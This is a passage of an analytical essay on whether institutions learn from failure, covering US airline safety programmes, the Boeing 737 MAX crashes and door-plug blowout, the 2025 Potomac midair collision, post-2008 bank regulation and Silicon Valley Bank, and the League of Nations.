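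The FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet the target. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who worked with the team, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Its members included Boeing, Airbus, the airlines' association, engine makers, NASA, the Defense Department and unions of pilots and controllers. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to action. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on another member's data without permission.

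The team began with the accident types that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as TWA 514's had done. Analysts took ten well-documented accidents from several countries, set out the chain of events in each, and looked for a remedy for every problem in the chain. They scored the resulting 106 possible remedies for effectiveness. A second group asked whether each could be paid for, would work in daily operations, and could go ahead without a long rule-making process. By October 2007 the team had approved 65 projects on this and other risks and completed 40.

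The team's analysts estimated that the projects had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73 percent, a little short of the target. They judged how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident in their records, which started in 1987, and then tracked how widely airlines had adopted it. The figure is the team's modeled estimate of its own results, but counts of actual crashes and deaths give broadly similar results. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported a 65 percent fall in fatal crashes over the decade, and the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) put the fall in fatality risk at 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

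The team's share of the credit for this is less clear. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and Barnett's worldwide figures suggest the risk was already halving about every ten years. Matthews put the cost of the projects at $540 million over 13 years, and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. Even if the team deserves only a small part of the credit, the projects were well worth the money.

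### Do the rules wait for deaths?

Critics have called the FAA a "tombstone agency" that acts only after people have died. Much of the history supports them. The reporting system was created only after TWA 514 crashed, although a near miss had already revealed the hazard. GAO's *Aviation Safety* observed in 2000 that the FAA's safety programme, which included the team's work, targeted problems that had contributed to fatal accidents. The team's scoring had the same bias. Projects earned points for reducing the risk of the kinds of accidents already on record, so a remedy for a hazard that had not yet destroyed an aircraft would have scored close to zero.

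The FAA says airlines now learn mostly from flights that land safely. Hank Krakowski, a United Airlines executive and co-chairman of the safety team, told the Arkansas newspaper that by 2007 there were too few crashes to provide a useful sample, so the team began using incident reports in its work on runway safety. The FAA then set up a programme that combines data from airlines, manufacturers and government, and by 2018 the operators supplying it accounted for 99 percent of American airline operations. The team based its latest 22 safety measures on this data.

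Terrain warnings are a good example. Devices that alert pilots when they fly too close to the ground had almost eliminated controlled flight into terrain among American airlines. But voluntary reports showed that the devices sometimes gave false alarms and that pilots were starting to disregard the warnings. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, the safety team adopted two measures to reduce them, and reports of false alarms fell. This correction did not take a fatal accident, and it is a rare case of people completing the last step of the learning cycle, which is to check whether the remedy still works.

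In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport with no control tower, and reported the mistake. A flooded electrical box turned out to have put out the runway lights, so the pilots had seen only the taxiway lights. If the crew had kept quiet for fear of punishment, another crew might have landed on the taxiway while an aircraft was standing on it.

The reply is fairly convincing for hazards that show up in ordinary flights before they kill anyone. It is weaker for hazards that come with a new design, as the 737 MAX later showed. The FAA and the airlines also built much of this system after the crashes of 1974 and the mid-1990s, so it took disasters to get them to look for hazards in ordinary flights.

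### Why learning worked here

Aviation fails often, and nearly all its failures are small. Even a terrible crash kills a few hundred people and leaves the rest of the industry able to investigate and change, and for each crash there are thousands of reports of lesser errors. But frequent failure is not enough to make flying safe. American general aviation, which includes private flying, has the same regulator, investigators and reporting system as the airlines, yet it had about 380 fatal accidents a year when GAO examined it in 2000. The FAA set it a much easier target than it set the airlines, a cut of about 20 percent. According to Flying magazine, the airlines' fatal accident rate fell by 74 percent while general aviation's showed no significant improvement for more than a decade. The magazine partly attributes this to safety courses mostly reaching pilots who are already careful. Nobody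 can retrain all private pilots the way an airline can retrain its whole workforce.

Crashes also leave evidence. Investigators usually have wreckage, recorders, radar tracks and maintenance records, and they can examine other aircraft of the same type. When key evidence is missing, they may be unable to explain the crash. Searchers never found the recorders of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, and the official investigation could not determine the cause.

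Rival airlines share an interest in safety because a crash at one frightens every airline's customers. The safety team came out of what Matthews called "a crisis of public confidence in air travel". An airline that shares a safety lesson gives away little of commercial value. Manufacturers and unions also benefit, and the confidentiality rules make it less risky for a company to admit a problem.

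Finally, aircraft change slowly. Airlines fly a model for decades, so a fault that investigators find after one crash usually exists in other aircraft too, and the repair remains useful for years. The safety team took about a year to analyse its first type of accident, and its plan for introducing remedies ran to 2020. It could work this slowly because most of the aircraft in service at the end were much like those it had studied at the start.

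## Can an institution forget what it learned? The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in nearly the same way in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017. The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Its judgements are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, test records and presentations.

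### One sensor

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which was first approved in 1967. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines and mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Its engineers compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS responds to the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the software moves a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. A false reading could therefore make the software push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

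Boeing expected pilots to deal with any such fault, and FAA guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and FAA rules did not require it to. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

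In March 2016 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and another senior manager let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Teal told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### What Boeing left out

Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new model without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had ordered 200, with an option on 191 more. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

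Hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it thought would take about two hours. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or its customers about the fault until after the first crash.

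The FAA might have caught more of this if it had done more of the checking itself. It authorises some Boeing employees, who are still paid by Boeing, to check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four authorised employees knew of the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA. One had agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. The people who approve new designs are far less independent than the NTSB.

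The committee called the result regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other aircraft, including the 787, where they overruled the engineers about lightning protection. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49 percent of responding staff thought safety concerns would not be addressed.

### The five months between the crashes

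On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor took off from Denpasar in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled until a third, riding in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the system moving the tail. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that cutting the power had saved the flight. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. As with TWA 514 in 1974, the crew had not heard how an earlier crew survived the same hazard.

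Airline maintenance was part of the cause, and the FAA later shut down the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. But the design let one bad sensor bring down the aircraft. In early November, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about the fault without naming MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft of its directive and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the software to airlines only after they asked about it.

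On 3 December the FAA estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. It nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a new version of the software, which it expected by July 2019. Steve Dickson, then the FAA's head, defended the decision in a report by Aerospace America, saying the agency had believed its directive to pilots would be enough.

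A rough calculation helps explain the decision. The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, but only a few hundred would be flying before the repair in July. If every aircraft carried the same risk each year, the chance of another crash before then would have been about one in 50. But the FAA had assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. Of the two Lion Air crews that had already faced it, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot. If half of all crews failed, the same arithmetic would give about one crash by July.

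On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. By 12 March regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but that evening the FAA still said there was "no basis" for doing so. It grounded the fleet the next day, after satellite data and a part from the wreckage had shown how similar the two flights were.

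Congress later ordered a review of how the FAA estimated risk. The National Academies panel that did the review made 13 recommendations, but according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel. An internal FAA review of MCAS, drafted a month before the second crash, had found no breach of the rules. The committee's staff reasonably concluded that the rules themselves were at fault.

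### The repair and the door plug

The FAA kept the MAX grounded until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they detect a steep angle, and the FAA made simulator training compulsory. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA still delegates much of the checking to company employees, but the act gives it a say over who they are and forbids managers to interfere with their work.

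The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Such systems help pilots sort out several warnings at once, and the FAA had excused the MAX from having one after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. When the deadline came, two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval. Congress partly rolled back the rule by exempting them in return for other safety improvements. Certification of the smaller one, the MAX 7, still dragged on for years. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*, reported on 4 December that the first delivery was imminent.

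On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit, known as a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the same factory, had warned his managers that schedule pressure was harming quality. By his account, he told one manager that the military would stop production in such conditions, and the manager replied that the military did not have to make a profit. The House committee published his account in 2020, but the reform that followed mostly concerned how the FAA approves designs, and the missing bolts were a manufacturing failure.

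This time the FAA limited production, to 38 aircraft a month at first and 42 from October 2025. The limit hurt Boeing because airlines pay much of the price on delivery. By the autumn of 2026 Boeing was trying to stabilize production at 47 a month, and Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributed the delay to a shortage of wings. Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. The FAA still has some control over the pace. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported in November that Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new assembly line and speed up production.

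The criminal case produced less. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for a suspended prosecution. The door plug blew out two days before that agreement expired. The Justice Department then decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department dropped the charge in exchange for further payments and spending on safety, and in November the judge dismissed the case, although he doubted that this served the public. Prosecutors tried only one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

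### The warnings over the Potomac

Boeing had kept important information from the FAA, but the FAA already had warnings before the collision that killed 67 people near Washington on 29 January 2025. An army helicopter hit a regional airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was following an FAA route along the Potomac that ran beneath the path to one of the runways, and neither the route nor its published altitudes kept helicopters and airliners apart. Safety depended largely on "visual separation", in which helicopter pilots watch for airliners and steer clear of them.

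The instructor on the helicopter twice told the controller that he could see the airliner, which was one of five approaching in the dark. The helicopter crew did not receive parts of two radio messages that might have corrected them. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and had 12 aircraft in all about 90 seconds before the collision. The airliner carried the collision-avoidance device that Congress had required after the Cerritos crash, but the device does not tell pilots to climb or descend when the plane is that close to the ground.

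In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) described what the safety databases had contained about traffic near the airport.

| What the data recorded | How often |
|---|---|
| Written reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners | more than 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance instructions to pilots | 15 a month |
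| Helicopter and airliner within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Helicopter and airliner within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Helicopter and airliner within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

The best-known figure comes from the third row. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB had found 15,214 such events between October 2021 and December 2024. Many were probably harmless, since a nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet. But even by the strictest measure, there was more than one encounter a week.

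FAA staff had no standard definition of a close encounter, and nobody searched some of the databases for them. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms. The army's own system contained no near misses, and the army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, so its safety staff did not know that the helicopters often flew too high. A working group of controllers and helicopter operators had noticed the danger and proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. Controllers also feared retaliation for raising safety issues. Aviation's reporting systems had collected the evidence, but no one was responsible for combining it and acting on it.

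The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls part of this the "normalization of deviance". She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On a series of earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came home safely, NASA's engineers and managers grew more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, describes something similar among controllers. Because visual separation "has repeatedly worked as expected", a busy controller finds it harder to notice when it is failing. A route can seem safe when only luck has kept its near misses from becoming collisions.

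Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" fits the MAX less well. Boeing's engineers had no long run of MCAS faults to get used to, and commercial pressure explains more of what they did. The decision to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash is closer to the pattern Vaughan described, since in February 2019 the FAA's head of safety called the crash a "one-off" to members of Congress.

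In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA. It listed the route's position and the FAA's failure to review the available data as part of the probable cause. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), equipment that picks up other aircraft's broadcast positions could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. In December 2025 the Senate passed a bill to require this equipment on aircraft using busy airspace. In February 2026 the bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required, and leaders of the House transportation committee were backing their own bill.

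### Did the system correct itself?

A defender of aviation can point out that all this is public because the system worked. Regulators grounded the MAX, Boeing replaced the faulty software, Congress changed the law, and an independent board blamed the government for the Washington collision. Even with both MAX crashes included, 2018 to 2022 was the safest period Barnett and Reig Torra measured, which would not have happened if the industry had forgotten its lessons.

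That is a good answer to anyone who thinks aviation safety has collapsed, but it is less convincing about the 157 people killed on Ethiopian 302, because the FAA had already identified the fault and estimated how many deaths it could cause. The correction came after that second crash and after other countries had acted. The door plug blowout then exposed a weakness that the first round of reform had largely missed, and the Washington collision exposed another in a different part of the FAA.

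The FAA could correct itself in some places and not in others, so Yudkowsky's law of continued failure does not quite describe it. Its staff could detect false terrain warnings in ordinary flight data, while other parts of the agency left a dangerous helicopter route in place. Even a regulator with a superb record can be badly wrong about a new design, particularly when most of its information comes from the company that stands to profit.

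## What did financial regulators learn from 2008, and did it last?

Before 2008, financial regulators did their job much worse than the FAA did before the 737 MAX. They let the biggest banks operate with almost no capital to absorb losses, and they did not know how much many firms owed one another. After the crisis, they tightened the rules more than at any time since the 1930s. Most of the new rules are still in force, but American officials have been loosening them since 2018 and continued to do so after a large bank failed in 2023.

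### What failed

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the past profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses first, so depositors and other lenders lose nothing until it runs out. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off a worldwide panic, had about $30 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders.

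Lehman also relied on loans that came due within days, often overnight. When lenders stopped renewing them, it needed cash at once. Other firms in the same position were selling the same kinds of assets, which pushed prices down further.

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. The insurer AIG had sold derivatives that covered other firms' losses on mortgage securities. Pairs of firms arranged such deals privately, so regulators couldn't see how much AIG might have to pay, or to whom. The day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the US government lent AIG $85 billion, fearing that its collapse would bring down the firms it had agreed to cover.

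### The new rules

In 2010 central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres agreed on the Basel III standards. Each government then had to write them into its own law. The same year, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, an 848-page law on banks, derivatives and consumer lending.

| What went wrong | Reform | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Banks had too little capital | Basel III capital ratio | Common equity of at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5 percent buffer |
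| Banks misjudged how risky their assets were | Basel III leverage ratio | Capital of at least 3 percent of all assets, whatever their risk |
| Firms relied on short-term loans | Basel III liquidity ratios | Enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a panic, and stable funding for a year |
| Nobody knew which banks could survive a deep recession | Annual stress tests | Enough capital to get through a severe imaginary recession |
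| Regulators couldn't see who owed what on derivatives | Central clearing | Standard derivatives go through a clearing house |
| Governments had no safe way to close a giant bank | Resolution plans | A plan for winding the bank up without public money |

To calculate its capital ratio, a bank weights each asset by risk, typically zero for its own government's bonds and 100 percent for an ordinary business loan. A bank with $100 of each therefore has $100 of risk-weighted assets. It needs $4.50 of common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, compared with $2 under the old minimum. It needs another $2.50 for the buffer, and if it dips into that, it must limit dividends and bonuses. The leverage ratio is a backup in case the risk weights are wrong, as they were before 2008 for mortgage securities with top credit ratings. The largest banks must also meet a capital surcharge, because their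 failure would do the most damage.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises large banks and runs the stress tests. Its staff invent a recession in which unemployment rises steeply and house prices fall, then estimate how much each bank would lose. After the first test, in 2009, regulators told ten of the nineteen largest banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. Since 2020 the estimated loss has helped set each bank's capital requirement.

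A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivative trade and collects collateral from both, so losses from one firm's failure do not pass directly to its trading partners. This also concentrates a great deal of risk in a few clearing houses. Regulators enforced the requirement for resolution plans, or "living wills", to some degree, and in April 2016 they rejected those of five big American banks.

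Congress left most of the detail of Dodd-Frank to regulators, who were slow to write it. Roberta Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reported that four years after the Act they had finished 52 percent of its 398 required rules and had not yet proposed 24 percent. Some rules were never finished, and John Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes the ones on bankers' pay. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 but paid bonuses of more than $3 million to 124 people, and Congress told regulators to curb pay that encouraged bankers to risk such losses. Regulators drafted rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but adopted neither version.

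### How capital absorbs a loss

Suppose two banks each hold $100 of assets. Bank A has $3 of capital and has borrowed $97. Bank B has $10 of capital and has borrowed $90. A recession then reduces the value of their assets.

| | Bank A (3%) | Bank B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital after a $2 loss | $1 | $8 |
| Assets it must then sell to restore its old ratio | about $65 | $18 |
| Capital after a $5 loss | –$2 | $5 |

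After the $5 loss, Bank A owes $97 and owns $95, so its lenders lose $2 unless the government pays. Bank B is still solvent. If Bank A instead loses $2, it survives but has to sell about two-thirds of its assets to get its capital back to 3 percent of assets. If many banks do this at once, prices fall and all of them lose more.

In good years, banks with less capital earn higher returns for their shareholders. A $1 profit is a 33 percent return for a bank with $3 of capital, but only 10 percent for a bank with $10. Shareholders keep all of the gain, while lenders or taxpayers bear part of a very large loss. Banks therefore always have a reason to press for lower capital requirements, unlike airlines, which share an interest in safety.

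### What the reforms achieved

According to the Federal Reserve, common equity at the largest American banks rose from 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5 percent at the end of 2014. This counts against Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, which exempts only systems that already did most things right. Bank regulation before 2008 was hardly such a system, yet within about six years regulators had largely fixed its most serious fault, which was letting banks hold too little capital.

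The first big test came in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the economy. Companies drew heavily on their credit lines, banks met the demand, and no large bank failed. But governments were also paying wages and guaranteeing loans, so banks faced far fewer defaults than they might have, and the test was gentler than 2008.

Financial firms outside the banking system were still vulnerable to runs in March 2020. Investors rushed to take cash out of money market funds, which make short-term loans to companies and banks. Hedge funds and others sold US government bonds so fast that trading in one of the world's safest markets began to break down. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of the bonds in about a month and, as in 2008, set up a programme to support money market funds. Romano had complained in 2014 that Dodd-Frank neglected runs on "shadow banks", firms that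 do some of the work of banks without the same regulation, and this episode supported her criticism.

### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically came under the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it eased the requirements for most of them. Coffee accepted that $50 billion had been too low but thought $250 billion might be too high. Countrywide, the largest American subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

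Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. It took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, whose market price fell when interest rates rose in 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) describes a review that found 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Customers therefore had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

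On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank that morning. The Basel liquidity rule is based on a 30-day panic, but SVB failed within two days of its announcement. Federal officials then guaranteed all its deposits. Two more banks in the same size range, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months.

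That April the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It gave four causes:

1. SVB's managers and board failed to manage its risks. They removed protection against rising interest rates, and changed their own assumptions to make the risks look smaller.
2. Supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and rated its liquidity "strong" until 2021.
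3. When supervisors did see problems, they acted slowly. Examiners noted weaknesses in how SVB handled interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022.
4. The 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own easing lowered the bank's requirements and made supervisors less assertive.

The review also conceded that stricter rules "may not have prevented" the failure. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises.

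Michelle Bowman, who later took over Barr's post, hired the consulting firm Starling to look again. In September 2026 she announced its first findings, which were that supervisors knew or should have known of the problems by March 2022, but examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act wrongly. Bowman said that the 2018 law had not caused the delays. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, as Once notes, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history. Critics pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that Bowman had voted for the easing.

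The two reviews agree that examiners were too cautious. bankregblog notes in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that, after 2008, outside reviewers at the New York Federal Reserve had also criticised "excessive risk aversion" and "delay from a consensus-driven culture". Officials had identified this fault more than a decade before SVB failed but had not fixed it. Bowman has cut the supervision division by about 30 percent. She now requires examiners to report each month on any case where they were unsure whether to act, which at least addresses the fault directly.

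Neither review had the independence of the NTSB. Barr and Bowman each led the supervisors being reviewed, and each reached a conclusion that suited the rules they already favoured. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution argued that Barr's review had left out facts embarrassing to the Federal Reserve, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

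### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

Four months after SVB failed, American regulators proposed their version of the last part of Basel III. They estimated that it would raise the capital large banks needed by about 16 percent. Banks lobbied hard against it, and in 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase by roughly half, but regulators never adopted either version.

In March 2026 US regulators replaced their earlier plan to raise bank capital requirements with proposals to lower them. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* gives the expected reductions in required capital as 4.8 percent for the biggest banks, 5.2 percent for midsize ones and 7.8 percent for smaller ones. These percentages are relative, so one of the biggest banks with a 10 percent requirement would need about 9.5 percent. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal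 Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

The package does contain one lesson from SVB. Certain midsize banks would have to count paper losses on some of their bonds when calculating capital, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. SVB had been free to ignore such losses. But the change excludes bonds that a bank says it will hold to maturity, which accounted for most of SVB's paper losses.

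Bowman's main argument for lower requirements is that strict rules push lending out of banks. In her June 2026 testimony, *Supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026), she said that banks' share of new mortgages had fallen from about 60 percent in 2008 to around 35 percent in 2023, while their non-bank competitors faced no comparable standards. This shift is a real drawback, and March 2020 showed how fragile some non-banks are, but it could equally justify stricter rules for non-banks.

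Regulators had already loosened the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks in late 2025. A leverage ratio treats a government bond like a risky loan, so a bank close to its limit has a reason to hold fewer bonds, even when the market badly needs buyers. For this reason, the Federal Reserve suspended part of the rule for a year during the pandemic. Bowman said in October that banks had used the extra room from the 2025 change to buy more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). The argument against the change is that the ratio is meant for times when everyone is wrong about what is safe. SVB, for example, failed because of its bonds, even though they carried almost no risk of default.

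On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to invite public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bowman argues that outsiders can find mistakes in models they can see, and that banks can plan better if their requirements are more stable. But a bank that knows the model in advance can also choose assets for which the model predicts smaller losses, and averaging delays the response when a bank weakens. The banks' projected loss of capital in the June 2026 test was the smallest since 2020, but the figures alone can't show whether the banks had become safer or the test easier.

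None of these changes brings bank capital close to its 2008 level. But the credit rating agency Fitch warned that gradually easing all three sets of rules could seriously weaken protection.

### Coffee's cycle and Romano's ratchet

Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, predicted much of this in 2012. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which lawmakers tighten the rules after a financial crisis, then regulators and lawmakers weaken them as public anger fades. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, he argues that small, well-funded groups usually out-lobby large, scattered ones such as depositors and investors. A crisis briefly lets politicians organise the larger group, but the smaller groups soon regain their advantage. Rules meant to prevent the collapse of the whole financial system are especially likely to be weakened, because they restrict lending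 and nearly everyone likes easy credit.

Coffee traces the cycle back to 1720, when Parliament banned new joint-stock companies without a royal charter. He attributes the ban to the South Sea Company's collapse, but Parliament passed it some months before the crash, with the company's support. American history fits the cycle better. The laws that Congress passed after the crash of 1929 stayed largely intact until the 1980s. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to accounting scandals, and regulators eased its most expensive requirement for smaller companies in 2006. Congress raised the Dodd-Frank threshold eight years after passing that law.

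Romano, a Yale law professor, sees nearly the opposite problem. Her "Iron Law" holds that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It therefore adopts existing proposals, many of which fit the problem poorly. The American system makes these laws so hard to repeal that mistakes accumulate with each crisis, which she calls a one-way ratchet.

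Her evidence on haste is good. Dodd-Frank made firms that package mortgages into securities keep 5 percent of the risk, on the theory that they had been careless because they sold it all. But many had kept large amounts, and the losses helped ruin them. The Act also made companies report on minerals from conflict zones, which had nothing to do with the crisis. Coffee himself concedes that banks' trading on their own account, which the Volcker rule bans, had not caused the crash.

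The ratchet theory has held up badly. Congress cut back Dodd-Frank in 2018 with votes from both parties, and regulators have since loosened much of the rest without Congress. Coffee's cycle explains this better, but by its logic the bank failures of 2023 should also have led to new laws. They didn't, probably in part because the government's guarantee of deposits left few ordinary victims. In 2018 Coffee thought Europe was better protected against rollback because no single party can take over its institutions. The European Union has since postponed part of its final Basel rules, partly to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage to American ones.

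Some loosening corrects real errors. A threshold set in dollars covers smaller and smaller banks as prices rise. The Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Such adjustments would remove one legitimate reason to reopen the rules.

Romano would go much further and make crisis laws expire after some years unless Congress renewed them following an expert review. She thinks this would reduce lobbying, because the losers would know they had a second chance when more evidence was in. She also argues that a rule regulators haven't finished by then was probably misconceived. The pay rules suggest another explanation, that banks resisted them until regulators gave up. An expiry date would reward that tactic, since an industry would only have to stall until the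 law lapsed. A compulsory review that left the rule in force unless Congress voted to remove it would provide the evidence Romano wants without rewarding delay in the same way.

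## Did the world wars teach states to build better institutions?

After each world war, the winning governments had to build much of their system of institutions from nothing, whereas financial regulators after 2008 were repairing a system that already existed. The First World War killed about 9 million soldiers. The Second killed about 16.6 million in battle and, with civilians, more than 60 million people, including about six million Jews whom Germany and its collaborators murdered.

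In 1919, the victors of the First World War tried to prevent another such war, but their attempt failed within twenty years. The victors of the Second World War began a new attempt before the fighting had ended. It produced the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and new laws of war, and led to the European Union.

### Repairing the League

In the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), members promised to protect one another against outside attack, but the League's Council could only "advise" them on how to keep the promise. Article 5, which *The Aims of the League of Nations* quotes, required every member at a meeting to agree, so one government could block most decisions. Members were supposed to cut off trade with an aggressor, but in practice each government decided for itself how far to comply.

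The League also lacked several great powers. Many American senators feared the League could take the country to war without Congress. President Woodrow Wilson refused the conditions they wanted to attach to the treaty, and the Senate voted it down. The Soviet Union joined only in 1934. Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in 1933, after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria, and Germany left the same year. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, partly because Britain and France wanted it as an ally against Germany.

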